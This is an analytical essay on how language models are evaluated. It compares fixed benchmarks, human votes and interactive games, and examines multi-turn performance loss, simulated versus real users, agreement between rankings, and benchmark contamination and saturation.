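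*Interactive Benchmarks* (Yue, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes a test designed to measure how well a model chooses its questions. The test uses 46 situation puzzles, short stories that seem to make no sense until one learns a hidden explanation. In each of 20 rounds, the model can ask a question or propose a solution. An LLM judge that knows the explanation answers questions only with "yes", "no", "both" or "irrelevant".

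None of the six tested models solved any puzzle without asking questions, largely because the team had picked puzzles that can't be solved from the story alone. With 20 rounds, Gemini 3 Flash solved 30.4%, GPT-5 mini 17.4% and Qwen3-max 4.3%. Going from five rounds to 20 raised Gemini 3 Flash's score by 13 points, from 17.4%, but barely helped Kimi K2 and Qwen3-max. The test is small, so a 13-point gain is only six puzzles.

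The maths part of the same study is weaker evidence. On 52 hard problems from HLE, models could ask a judge that had the worked solution whether an intermediate step was right. Grok 4.1 Fast solved 76.9% this way. Without the judge, models did much worse, even when they made repeated attempts using roughly as much text. Yue and colleagues conclude that repeated attempts underestimate ability. But whenever the judge rejects a step, the model gets information it had not worked out for itself. The gap therefore shows how well a model uses a knowledgeable helper rather than how well it does mathematics alone.

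Interaction also involves more than one ability. Qwen3-max, which came last on the puzzles, earned the most in a repeated game where two players choose between cooperating and betraying each other. Hakimov and colleagues found no rank correlation between clembench games and BrowseComp, an interactive web-search test, although they compared only five models.

### Requests that arrive in pieces

People often leave out details at first. A patient might ask about edema, mention one turn later that both ankles are swollen, and then add that she has started a new medicine. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) imitated this by splitting complete problems into pieces, which a simulated user revealed one turn at a time. According to *Context Branching for LLM Conversations* (2025), the study included more than 200,000 simulated conversations with 15 models,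 and performance fell by 39% on average.

Laban and colleagues ran the same problems many times to find out whether the models had become less able or just less consistent. They called a model's score in its better runs (the 90th percentile) its aptitude, and the gap between its better and worse runs its unreliability. *SeDT* (2026) reports that in their experiments aptitude fell by 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%. This is probably the best evidence for the sceptic, because the models could still solve most of the problems in conversation, though much less dependably.

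Results for newer models are mixed. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested ten of them with the same two measures. When the models could look up documents, scores fell by only 1.9 points in their better runs and by 8.2 in their worse runs, which again looks like noise. Without documents, aptitude fell and unreliability stayed about the same.

Part of the loss comes from the models' own earlier replies. A model may guess at a missing detail in its first answer and then treat the guess as a fact. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) found that a model's maths scores partly recovered when its earlier replies were deleted from the conversation. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, also reduced the loss by adding a program that rewrites the user's messages as clear instructions before they reach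 the model.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the interaction between user and model breaks down, and that the models don't lack capability. That depends on what counts as a capability. The models can solve a problem once it is fully stated, but working out what a person wants while they are still explaining it is also an ability, and the one a patient needs from the model here. It also seems trainable, since a training method described in *Found in Conversation* (2026) recovered 75% to 100% of the loss. A developer who tested only complete problems would have missed that loss.

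### Games and tests of single abilities

Momentè and colleagues compared general benchmarks and games with tests of single mental abilities to find out which abilities each kind of evaluation depends on. They tested eight open-weight models with between 7 and 72 billion parameters, from the OLMo 2, Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Falcon 3 families. The general benchmarks were MMLU and BBH, which is a mixed collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The games came from clembench and included Taboo, Wordle and the drawing game.

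Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B are about the same size and did about equally well on MMLU and BBH, but their scores on several games were far apart. Momentè and colleagues infer that games are better than these benchmarks at telling models apart and that size alone doesn't make a model good at interaction. But a test can also separate models because it is noisy or measures something irrelevant. Momentè and colleagues also compared scores as ratios, which can make a small difference look large when both scores are low.

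The researchers mostly used existing tests for the single abilities. In the working-memory test, for example, the model receives a series of letters and has to determine whether the current one matches the letter three places back. The researchers then calculated Kendall's tau between the model rankings. The game in this table is Private/Shared, in which a customer gives details to a service agent and has to keep track of what the agent already knows. A star marks correlations that would arise less than 5% of the time if the two rankings were unrelated.

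| Ability tested | Correlation with MMLU | Correlation with the game |
|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 0.93* | 0.33 |
| Understanding implied meaning, such as irony | 0.93* | 0.33 |
| Working memory | 0.50 | 0.62* |
| Emotional intelligence | 0.36 | 0.98* |
| Inferring what others know | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| Social common sense | −0.21 | −0.04 |
| Following instructions | 0.64* | 0.69* |

Momentè and colleagues conclude that reasoning matters for both kinds of evaluation, while working memory and emotional intelligence correlate significantly only with games. The working-memory result is fragile, because the difference between its two correlations, 0.50 and 0.62, reflects roughly two of the 28 pairs of models, and only the higher correlation passes the significance threshold.

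The gap for emotional intelligence is much larger. But the table doesn't show that social skills in general matter more in games. The test of implied meaning, surely a social skill, correlated far better with MMLU than with the games, and the test of social common sense correlated with neither. The study reports 84 correlations, so about four would pass the threshold by chance even if nothing were related. Momentè and colleagues call the link between games and social skills speculative.

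Another problem with using this result against fixed questions is that the emotional intelligence test is itself reference-based. The model reads a short dialogue and rates how strongly a character feels four emotions, and a program compares the ratings with reference ratings. If the correlation of 0.98 is real, it shows that MMLU misses something that a different fixed test can measure.

The models are also old now, and the team had them answer without reasoning step by step. Current models usually write out their reasoning, which may somewhat reduce the demand on working memory. No study appears to have repeated the analysis on current models. In the closest one, from August 2026, Hakimov and colleagues compared game rankings with other leaderboards but included no tests of individual abilities.

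### What people's judgements add

A patient who compares two explanations of edema can notice that one left out what to do next, sounded alarming or answered a question she hadn't asked. Programs that check whether a task succeeded can miss these problems.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, measured how much such a program misses. They recruited 451 people to play customers in 165 tasks from τ-bench, such as changing a flight or returning an order. GPT-5.2 was the customer service agent. At the end of each conversation, the program checked whether the company's database matched the expected result, and the customer rated the agent. The customers rated one model instead of voting between two, but both methods rely on the user's impression.

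The two verdicts often differed. Among conversations that failed the program's check, customers judged 70.6% successful. Among those that passed, they judged 33% unsuccessful or only partly successful. Their ratings for efficiency and overall quality were nearly the same for both groups. One reason is that the check can't distinguish an agent that mishandled a request from one that rightly refused it under company rules.

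Zhou and colleagues see this as a weakness of the automatic check, and earlier audits had found faulty tasks in τ-bench. But the customers could also be wrong. Their screen showed both the agent's messages and its actions in the database, but people recruited online may not have checked those actions closely.

Votes also don't record why people preferred a model. A 55% win rate doesn't show whether they liked its accuracy, completeness or tone, or what they were able to do afterwards. A programmer who runs the code before voting has good evidence about the reasoning behind it, so Yue and colleagues go too far when they call votes unsuitable for assessing reasoning. Their objection is stronger when voters can't check the result.

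### What people achieve with a model

Researchers can also measure what people get done with a model's help. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) tested GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B alone on 396 MMLU questions about mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. People recruited online then answered the same questions with help from one of the models. They could write whatever they liked to the model and earned ten cents for each correct answer.

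On its own, GPT-4o was 25 percentage points more accurate than Llama. When people used the models, the gap was 9 points, or 5 if they had first tried the question themselves. People often did worse with GPT-4o than it did alone, and they caught some of Llama's mistakes.

Chang and colleagues also found that noise alone couldn't explain the difference on these questions. Across the questions, the model's accuracy on its own had a correlation of about 0.45 with the accuracy of people using it. If the underlying accuracies had been the same and the measured ones differed only because of the limited number of answers, the correlation would have been between 0.88 and 0.94.

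Only 34% of the conversations followed the pattern assumed in benchmark testing, in which the user enters the question almost word for word and accepts the model's answer. The team also looked at conversations in which people using GPT-4o got a question wrong that the model alone had got right in all 50 attempts. The model gave the right answer in only 36% of these conversations. Usually the person had asked something slightly different or left out a necessary detail, and the model had answered wrongly or given no clear answer.

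The gap between models' and users' performance was wider in a study of medical advice. *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025) gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical situations and asked them what might be wrong and what they should do. The models alone identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people who used any other source they chose. Tests with simulated patients did not predict these failures.

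Both studies used older models, and newer ones may ask better questions when a request is vague. Participants were also answering assigned questions. A patient with swollen ankles knows more about her own symptoms than they did, and has more reason to press for a clear answer.

### Simulated users and real ones

Most interactive tests use a model in place of a person, so their value depends partly on how well the model imitates a person. Zhou and colleagues ran the same 165 tasks with 31 simulated customers. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people, but its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching up to 77.8%.

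The simulated customers were too helpful. A real customer might write, "Hi, I need help with a return under Sarah", while a simulated one tends to supply the full name, email address and order number at once. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o was polite three times as often as people were. When the agent made a mistake, people complained, while simulators tended to try another approach. More capable models weren't reliably better at playing customers. Telling GPT-5 mini how real customers behave made some of its behavior more realistic but lowered its overall similarity to people.

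*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Simulation overestimated agents' performance on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on the hardest ones. It was least accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. A test that relies on simulated users could therefore miss a model's problems with particular groups of users.

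In *InteractiveWorld*, by contrast, Gemini 3.1 Pro was a fairly good substitute for a person in the role of the wearer. Wang and colleagues had three people play the wearer in 36 of the tasks, and the success rates of four assistants differed by 2 to 7 percentage points from those with Gemini. With Claude Fable 5.1 as the assistant, Gemini and a given person had the same outcome on 84% of tasks on average, compared with 85% for two people.

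The likely reason is that the wearer only had to follow instructions, while a τ-bench customer has to explain a problem, decide what to mention and react to mistakes. Three people is also a very small sample. Still, a model can probably stand in for someone who only has to carry out clear instructions, but a worried patient who doesn't know which details matter is much harder to imitate.

Training simulated users on real conversations helps, though it may not help enough. In *ChatBench*, an ordinary simulated user predicted people's accuracy on each question worse than testing the model alone did. Its correlations were 0.41 for GPT-4o and 0.39 for Llama, compared with 0.49 and 0.61 for the model alone. After Chang and colleagues trained the simulator on their participants' conversations, its correlations rose to 0.63 for GPT-4o and 0.65 for Llama. For Llama, that was only slightly better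 than testing the model alone.

### An experiment to settle the question

Together, the diagnosis study and *ChatBench* make it unlikely that conversation only adds noise, but they don't show how much an interactive test adds for someone choosing among current models. To find out, researchers could build on the experiment proposed for games, which would test what real patients understand after a model has explained a letter. They could test about 20 models on the same letters with fixed questions, with a simulated patient and with real people, who would also say which explanations they preferred.

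The fixed questions should cover every point in the conversation where the model has to make a decision, and each should include a correct record of the conversation up to that point. This would deal with the problem of length in *InteractiveWorld*. If a model makes five decisions and gets each one right 90% of the time, it should complete the conversation without a mistake about 59% of the time. A live success rate well below that would point to an extra difficulty, such as the model being misled by its own earlier replies. A higher rate would suggest that the model can recover from mistakes.

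The researchers would also need to run each test twice, because two noisy tests of the same ability can correlate weakly. A standard correction is

*r*(true) = *r*(observed)/√(*r*₁ × *r*₂),

where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the correlations of each test with its own repeat. Suppose that fixed questions and live conversations correlate at 0.6 across the models. If each test correlates at 0.6 with its own repeat, the corrected figure is 1, and the sceptic is right that both measure the same thing. If each correlates at 0.9 with its repeat, the corrected figure is only 0.67, and the live test is measuring something else as well.

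The main obstacle is recruiting enough people. If about 60% of them understand their letter, detecting a 10-point difference between two models with 80% probability takes roughly 380 conversations per model, and a 5-point difference takes about 1,500. Twenty models would need about 7,500 to 30,000 conversations. The researchers could then use letters and models they had set aside to check whether adding the simulated patient to fixed questions and preferences improves predictions of what people understand. If it does, the simulated patient reveals an ability that matters to patients and that the other two methods miss.

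## Whether the three approaches rank models alike

Fixed tests, votes and games produce rankings of models that agree only partly. If the rankings were all the same, a developer could run whichever evaluation was cheapest and skip the other two. It is hard to tell how much the disagreement matters, because most comparisons cover ten models or fewer, and chance can easily change the order of so few.

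### Games compared with votes and exams

In their 30-language study, Hakimov and colleagues compared all three approaches on five models. They ranked the models by English clemscore and checked that order against Arena's ranking and against published scores on GPQA Diamond, HLE and the web-search test BrowseComp.

The rankings from the games and GPQA Diamond agree on seven of the ten pairs of models, so Kendall's tau is (7 − 3)/10 = 0.40. In the games, GPT-5.4 came first and Claude Opus 4.8 second, followed by Nemotron-3-Ultra in third place, GLM-5.2 in fourth and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in last. On GPQA Diamond, the order was Claude, GPT-5.4, GLM, DeepSeek and Nemotron. The two rankings disagree on three pairs: GPT-5.4 and Claude, Nemotron and GLM, and Nemotron and DeepSeek.

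Chance alone often produces such a figure. Five models can stand in 120 different orders, and 14 of those differ from any given ranking on two pairs or fewer. A random ranking would therefore reach a tau of 0.60 or more about 12% of the time. The last column gives this probability for each comparison:

| Compared with the games | Pairs in the same order | Pairs reversed | Tau | Chance of a tau this high or higher |
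|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | 8 | 2 | 0.60 | 12% |
| GPQA Diamond | 7 | 3 | 0.40 | 24% |
| HLE | 6 | 4 | 0.20 | 41% |
| BrowseComp | 5 | 5 | 0.00 | 59% |

Much of the disagreement comes from Nemotron, which ranked third in the games but 91st on Arena. If it ranked lowest of the five models on Arena, as that position suggests, it accounts for both reversed pairs. Hakimov and colleagues conclude that it plays reliably but isn't a model people like to chat with.

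But Nemotron's third place is uncertain. In English it beat GLM by 2.6 points and DeepSeek by 3.4, in a single run, but it came behind both when scores were averaged over all 30 languages. Using that average instead of the English score would raise tau to 0.80 for GPQA Diamond, 0.60 for HLE and 0.40 for BrowseComp. The average isn't a better measure for this purpose, because it also reflects how well a model handles languages like Irish or Maltese, but the change shows how much tau depends on one model.

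Scores on the other tests were also close. Four of the five models scored between 90.1% and 93.6% on GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions and therefore a standard error of about 2 points. The top three on BrowseComp were within one point of each other. These scores also came from the developers themselves, who used different procedures.

Hakimov and colleagues acknowledge that five models are too few for statistical significance, but they note that agreement with the games falls as the tests move away from interactive language use. They would expect this if games measure something the other tests miss. BrowseComp doesn't fit this pattern well. It requires a model to search over many steps and respond to what it finds, yet it agreed with the games less than a science exam did.

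### Ten models from one base

*RSI Arena*, from October 2026, is a much better controlled comparison, though it includes no games. Ten AI models acted as researchers, and each had six days and the same budget to train a new model. They all started from the same base model, which had learned from text but not yet been trained to answer questions as an assistant. The ten new models therefore had the same size and background knowledge. The same team tested them all.

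The team ran 20 benchmarks on the new models and rated them using 795 blind votes on their answers. A model's benchmark progress is its median over 12 benchmarks, on a scale where 0% is the base model's performance and 100% is that of NVIDIA's own finished version of the base model.

| New model trained by | Benchmark progress | WildBench | AIME 2026 | Rating | Rating with style control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
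| GPT-6 Astra | 76% | −7.4 | 20.0% | 1161 | 1095 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47% | −13.4 | 11.2% | 1043 | 1038 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 42% | −16.3 | 0.0% | 992 | 1025 |
| GLM-5.3 | 52% | −13.7 | 6.7% | 1064 | 1024 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 57% | −14.9 | 6.7% | 983 | 1002 |
| Kimi K3 | 35% | −26.9 | 0.0% | 962 | 982 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 41% | −17.5 | 10.4% | 967 | 981 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 45% | −28.7 | 66.7% | 913 | 938 |
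| Step 5 Preview | 32% | −24.5 | 0.0% | 936 | 934 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 41% | −27.2 | 10.0% | 796 | 887 |

The study measures agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which uses the distance each model moves between two rankings:

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1)).

Here *d* is the difference between a model's two positions and *n* is the number of models. The Muse-trained model, for example, was fifth in benchmark progress and ninth in the ratings without style control, so its *d* is 4. The squared differences for all ten models add up to 44, which gives a correlation of 0.73.

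The two rankings order 36 of the 45 pairs of models the same way, which gives a Kendall's tau of 0.60. Tau was also 0.60 for games and Arena, but with the ten models here, a random ranking would agree this well less than 1% of the time. Benchmarks and people clearly agreed to some extent. The degree of agreement is less certain, since the 95% interval for the correlation of 0.73 runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.9.

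Individual benchmarks varied widely in how well they correlated with the human ratings. WildBench, on which a language model judges answers to real users' requests, had a correlation of 0.95, and its ranking differed from the human one only in four swaps of neighbouring models. Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark with an LLM judge, reached 0.85. Both tests imitate preference votes, so their high correlations aren't surprising, but the coding test SciCode (0.82) and GPQA Diamond (0.77), which use reference answers, came close. The correlations were much lower for two mathematics competitions, AIME 2026 (0.10) and HMMT (−0.30).

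### The best model at mathematics

The Muse-trained model scored 66.7% on AIME, more than three times the score of any other new model, but ranked eighth of ten in human votes after style control. It was trained on long worked solutions, and its correct AIME answers used a median of 6,475 tokens of reasoning. The benchmark allowed at least 32,768 tokens per answer, but the voting site allowed only 2,048, which ruled out much of what the model did well. In 8.6% of its answers on the site, the reasoning used up the limit and the program had to prompt the model for a final answer.

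AIME was also too hard to rank the other nine models reliably. It has 30 questions, and three of the models got none right. For a model that gets 10% right, the standard error is about 5 points, so most of the order below the top two is unreliable. Leaving out the Muse-trained model would raise the correlation between AIME and the ratings from 0.10 to about 0.45. With ten models, any correlation between −0.65 and 0.65 could be due to chance, so neither competition result shows that mathematical ability is unrelated to what people like.

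### Scores lost to answer format

Answers on GPQA Diamond had to end with a line such as "Answer: B". The team asked each of the 198 questions eight times with the options in different orders, which produced 1,584 answers per model. The Step-trained model omitted the line in 1,504 of them and scored 2.3%, far below the 25% expected from random guessing. About 45% of the 80 answers that the program could read were correct. Similarly, 400 of the GLM-trained model's 485 answers on a test of long documents lacked a required opening. People don't need a particular last line to understand an answer, so a model that omits it can score near zero on such a test and still get as many votes from people.

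The longer answer won 72% of the decisive votes. Its share rose from 57% when the two answers were nearly equal in length to 81% when one was more than 6.7 times as long. But controlling for style barely changed the ratings' correlation with benchmark progress, which was 0.72 afterward. Either length wasn't the main source of disagreement or the correction missed part of its effect. Median answer length still correlated at 0.72 with the corrected ratings, perhaps because some short answers really were poor. A fifth of the DeepSeek-trained model's answers were under 150 characters.

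### More training, guided by votes

In the second stage, each AI researcher received the votes on its own model and had three more days to improve it. The team then repeated both evaluations. To compare the two rounds of voting, the team measured how far each model's result was from that of NVIDIA's version, which was included in both rounds.

Eight of the ten models moved up relative to NVIDIA's version in the style-controlled ratings. The changes in ratings and benchmark progress had a correlation of −0.19, so models that gained more in people's ratings did not tend to gain more on benchmarks. The DeepSeek-trained model gained 172 rating points, but its benchmark progress rose by only 4 percentage points. Its median answer grew from 61 to 508 tokens. The MiniMax-trained model gained 68 rating points, but its benchmark progress fell by 18 percentage points.

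Much of the MiniMax-trained model's drop on GPQA Diamond came from formatting errors. Its score fell from 48.3% to 4.7% as the number of answers missing the required last line rose from 80 to 1,435. Among the answers that the program could read, about 51% were correct in the first stage and 50% in the second. These answers may not be typical of the rest, but they give no sign that the model had lost scientific knowledge.

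The lack of a relationship between the changes is also weak evidence. With ten models, an observed correlation of −0.19 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.5. Five of the models' ratings moved by 14 points or less, while the standard error of each change was about 30 points. The drop in the overall correlation between benchmark progress and style-controlled ratings, from 0.72 to 0.30 in the second stage, could also be due to chance.

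### Larger comparisons with human ratings

Other studies have collected far more human judgements, though not always on more models. *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models from Natural Language Processing Benchmarks* (Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues, 2025) used 160 benchmarks and more than 2,000 paid annotators, who compared each model's answers with GPT-3.5's in over 13,000 conversations. Most benchmarks correlated strongly with the annotators' judgements. The correlation was negative for safety and for attempts to provoke dishonest or harmful answers, possibly because more capable models were easier to misuse.

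But the study covered only four models, all versions of Llama 2 with between 7 and 70 billion parameters. Almost any test that gets easier for larger models would put these four in the same order, whatever ability it measures. Adding more benchmarks can't fix this, because four models give only six pairs to compare.

In two studies of smaller languages, how well benchmark scores agreed with human judgments depended on the benchmark. *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) found a rank correlation above 0.80 between average scores on Basque benchmarks and votes by Basque speakers. The agreement was especially strong for tests written in Basque rather than translated from English. On average, Spanish benchmarks did not correlate with the votes. In *Estonian Native Large Language Model Benchmark* (2025), correlations with human ratings ranged from 0.86 for school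 exams to 0.44 for news summaries. The study suggests that the automatic scores for summaries, which measure word overlap with a reference, may miss differences in quality.

WildBench's close match with people may also be unusual. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) had LLM judges compare many models' answers with those of a fixed opponent. Across different opponents, the resulting rankings had an average Kendall's tau of 0.48 with Arena's, so they ordered about 74% of model pairs the same way. WildBench's ranking matched that of the people in *RSI Arena* on 41 of 45 pairs, or 91%.

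Agreement also depends on how different the models are. Ramaswamy, Demeure and Rrapaj (2025), in *Model Consistency as a Cheap yet Predictive Proxy for LLM Elo Scores*, had 24 models act as judges and measured how consistently each picked the same winner when two other models met repeatedly. This score had a correlation of 0.91 with the judges' own Arena ratings, which ran from 1008 to 1315. Among the strongest group of models, the correlation was only 0.12. The groups were small, but some fall is to be expected. If a test has a correlation *r* with ratings across a wide range of models, and the ratings in a narrower group vary only *u* times as much, the correlation in that group should be about

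*r*′ = *ru*/√(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²).

With *r* = 0.9 and a quarter of the original spread, this gives a correlation of 0.46. A benchmark could therefore separate good models from bad ones almost as well as votes do and still not help much to predict which of the leading models people will prefer. Buyers are usually choosing among the leading models. The top five models on Arena in mid-November were within 22 points of each other, while the ten in *RSI Arena* spanned 208 points even with style control.

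### Evidence for one general ability

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, which is the strongest reason to expect the three approaches to rank models alike. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics, and 0.68 for those in different categories.

Factor analysis identifies a few hidden quantities that could explain such correlations. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one factor explained 75% of the variation in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found that one factor explained almost 70% of the variation in a different collection of scores, although two other factors were also larger than chance would produce.

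Even with a factor this large, two tests can rank many pairs of models differently. If the factor explains 75% of the variation on each test, and the rest is unrelated, their scores will correlate at 0.75. For normally distributed scores, Kendall's tau is then (2/π) × arcsin(0.75), or about 0.54, which means the tests will rank 23% of model pairs in opposite orders. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) also found a single general factor, but the correlation between the coding test HumanEval and MMLU-Pro was only 0.04.

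Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the factor often stands for model size rather than an ability, because larger models do better on nearly everything. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering many years of releases will tend to agree, since almost any test ranks a 2025 model above one from 2019. Studies also disagree on the number of factors. *ADELE technical blog* cites one study that found three and another that found one, and argues that such analyses need a wider range of tests.

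Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found a large general component in benchmark scores and a much weaker second one. Claude models scored high on the second, which goes with strength at operating software and weakness at vision and advanced mathematics. The article suggests that the general component could come from one underlying ability that improves everything, or from developers working on many separate abilities at once because customers want them all. If the second explanation is right, a developer that focused only on exams could produce a model that did well on them and badly in votes or games.

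Balrog, a benchmark of games, had nearly as much weight in the general component as GPQA Diamond (0.27 and 0.30). This suggests that at least some game scores rise with exam scores. None of these analyses appears to include human votes, so they can't show whether votes correlate with the same factor.

### Noise, format or different abilities

Noise explains some of the disagreement. The style-controlled ratings in the first stage of *RSI Arena* had a standard deviation of 60 points across the ten models, and each had a standard error of about 25. Chance therefore produced about 25²/60², or 17%, of their variation. A benchmark that matched people's true preferences perfectly would have an expected correlation with these ratings of √0.83, or 0.91. Noise in the ratings accounts for about a third of the gap between 0.72 and 1. In the second stage the models were closer together, and the same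 calculation gives an expected correlation of about 0.81. Noise in the benchmarks would lower both figures.

Format and test conditions probably explain more. Without the Muse-trained model, which had too little room to reason on the voting site, the first-stage correlation would rise from 0.73 to about 0.85. Without both that model and the MiniMax-trained one, the second-stage correlation would rise from 0.30 to about 0.62. Leaving out the models that fit worst always improves a correlation, so these figures exaggerate the effect. But in both cases the comparison had a specific fault unrelated to people's tastes.

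Much of the disagreement between benchmark rankings seems to come from differences in how familiar each model is with each kind of task. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) gave every model the same extra training for each benchmark before testing it. Across 61 models and 24 benchmarks, the average Kendall's tau between rankings rose from 0.52 to 0.76, according to Papernotes' summary of the paper.

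Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, got a similar result with only one solved example per benchmark. After that example, each model practised on the test questions without the answer key, treating its own most common answer as correct. Rankings on two mathematics tests, GSM8K and MathQA, became much more alike. Before the practice, versions of one model with extra training in reasoning led the original by an average of 27 points. The practice nearly closed that gap, though one kind of version stayed ahead. These experiments measure what a model could do after practice, but a patient asking about edema uses the model without that practice.

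Some of the remaining disagreement probably arises because the approaches test different abilities, but rankings alone can't show how much. The diagnosis study in which weaker models asked better questions is stronger evidence, because it gave the models the same cases in both formats. None of the rank comparisons between exams, votes and games was as well controlled.

### Data that would separate the explanations

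*RSI Arena* has released the models that its AI researchers trained, so anyone could run clembench on them to add the missing game results. The first step would be to measure noise by splitting the votes, benchmark items and game episodes into random halves and comparing the rankings from each half. If the rankings from two halves of the votes disagreed as much as votes and benchmarks do, noise would be enough to explain the disagreement between votes and benchmarks.

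To test for side effects, the researchers could set the same token limit in every evaluation and mark each benchmark answer twice, once by the strict rule and once with a program that accepts correct answers in any clear format. They could also collect votes on answers edited to the same length and layout, without changing their content. If the rankings then moved closer together, format and style had caused some of the difference.

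A difference in ability should remain after these changes and appear again with new questions, voters and games. For instance, if Nemotron is better at games than at chat, it should still rank well above its Arena position on games that are new to it.

Ten models would be too few for a firm answer. It takes about 30 to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true correlation of 0.73 from one of 0.9. The models should also be close in strength, because choosing between a leading model and one from 2019 doesn't require a new study.

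## How scores become inflated or outdated

A score that was informative when a test came out can be misleading a year later. It may be inflated, for example because models trained on the test's questions (leakage), or outdated because the test is saturated. In their feature table, Schlangen and colleagues rate the danger of leakage and saturation as high for fixed tests and as low or very low for votes and games. The evidence supports the ratings for fixed tests, but scores from votes and games have been easier to inflate than the table suggests, and one interactive test saturated within about six months.

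### How questions reach the training data

Developers train language models on large collections of web text. Test-makers usually publish their questions so that others can check and reuse them, and people then copy the questions to other sites, discuss them and post solutions. The next collection may include all of this. A model trained on it could reproduce the answer to a test question without having learned anything that helps it answer other questions.

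Developers can filter out exact copies of test items, but *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that contamination can remain in paraphrases, fragments of solutions, online discussions and synthetic text that carries the same information. Contamination is hard to distinguish from legitimate learning. A model trained on many explanations of edema has learned the subject, whereas one trained on a reworded test item may have learned only that item.

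Scores can also rise without copying. If developers keep the training methods that raise their score on a popular benchmark, their methods gradually become tailored to that benchmark. Bean and colleagues therefore expect some contamination even when everyone acts in good faith.

### Measuring contamination

The most direct way to check whether a model was trained on test questions is to search its training data for them, but most leading developers don't publish that data. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) searched public collections of web text instead. In one large collection that ends in 2022, it found 27.7% of the items in MMLU, 16.2% in MMLU-Pro and 32.6% in ARC-Challenge, a school science test.

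These percentages don't show how much scores rose. Suppose that a model would get a share *p* of the items right without any leak, that a share *c* of the items leaked, and that the model remembers every leaked answer. Its score is then

*p* + *c*(1 − *p*).

If a model memorized the answers to the 27.7% of MMLU questions with exact copies in its training data, a true score of 70% would rise to about 78%, and a true score of 90% to about 93%. The real effect is probably smaller, because models don't memorize all their training data, though paraphrased questions in that data could add to it.

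Researchers can also test the model itself, often by rewording a benchmark's questions or changing the numbers in them to see whether the score falls. According to *Test of Time* (2025), such studies have consistently found lower scores on the new versions. But a lower score doesn't prove that the model had memorised the originals, since the rewording may have made the questions harder or less clear.

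A newly written version of the test, such as GSM1k for the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, gives better evidence. If a model gets 80% on 1,000 old items and 72% on 1,000 new ones, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 4 to 12 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop. The new items could still be harder than the old ones. *Excess Separability* (2026) recommends that test-makers avoid this problem by setting aside a random part of the items before they publish the rest. The two parts should then be equally hard on average, and nobody has to pay for a new test later.

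Another comparison is between a model's scores on questions from before and after the date its training data ends. The model can't have seen the later questions, but they may differ in subject or difficulty. Such differences can also make contamination detectors look better than they are, because a detector can score well by telling old text from new without detecting whether the model was trained on it. *Excess Separability* cites a detector that examines a model's internal activity and was tested without the age of the text as a clue. On a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, it scored 54.0 for items that had appeared once in the training data and 51.9 for items that had appeared twice.

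Test-makers could make a test easier to find in training data by adding a canary, a unique string of characters that developers can use to filter out the test and that outsiders can look for later. BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks, has a canary, but MMLU and MATH do not.

*Benchmark Contamination* (2026) distinguishes five kinds of contamination and concludes that keeping the test questions private addresses only one of them. Another kind occurs during the test itself, for example when a model with web access finds the answers online.

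The ARC-AGI tests show how a private test can lose its value even if its questions never leak. In each ARC-AGI-1 or ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, the model sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, scores models on private puzzles. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the third test in the series, developers can still have a model generate and solve millions of similar puzzles and then train on the solutions.

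The foundation believes that something like this happened, by accident or on purpose. It prompted Gemini 3 with grids of numbers and didn't mention ARC-AGI or colours. In its reasoning, the model still called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours ARC-AGI uses for those numbers. This is good evidence that the model had trained on ARC-AGI material, but it doesn't show how much that training raised its score.

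### When leading models reach the ceiling

Saturation can happen without contamination, because models may have become good enough to answer nearly everything. In November 2026, ARC Prize listed the newest models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and between 92.5% and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2. The winning entry in ARC Prize's 2025 contest, which strictly limits computing power, had scored only 24% on ARC-AGI-2. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner of the 2026 contest scored 91.25%.

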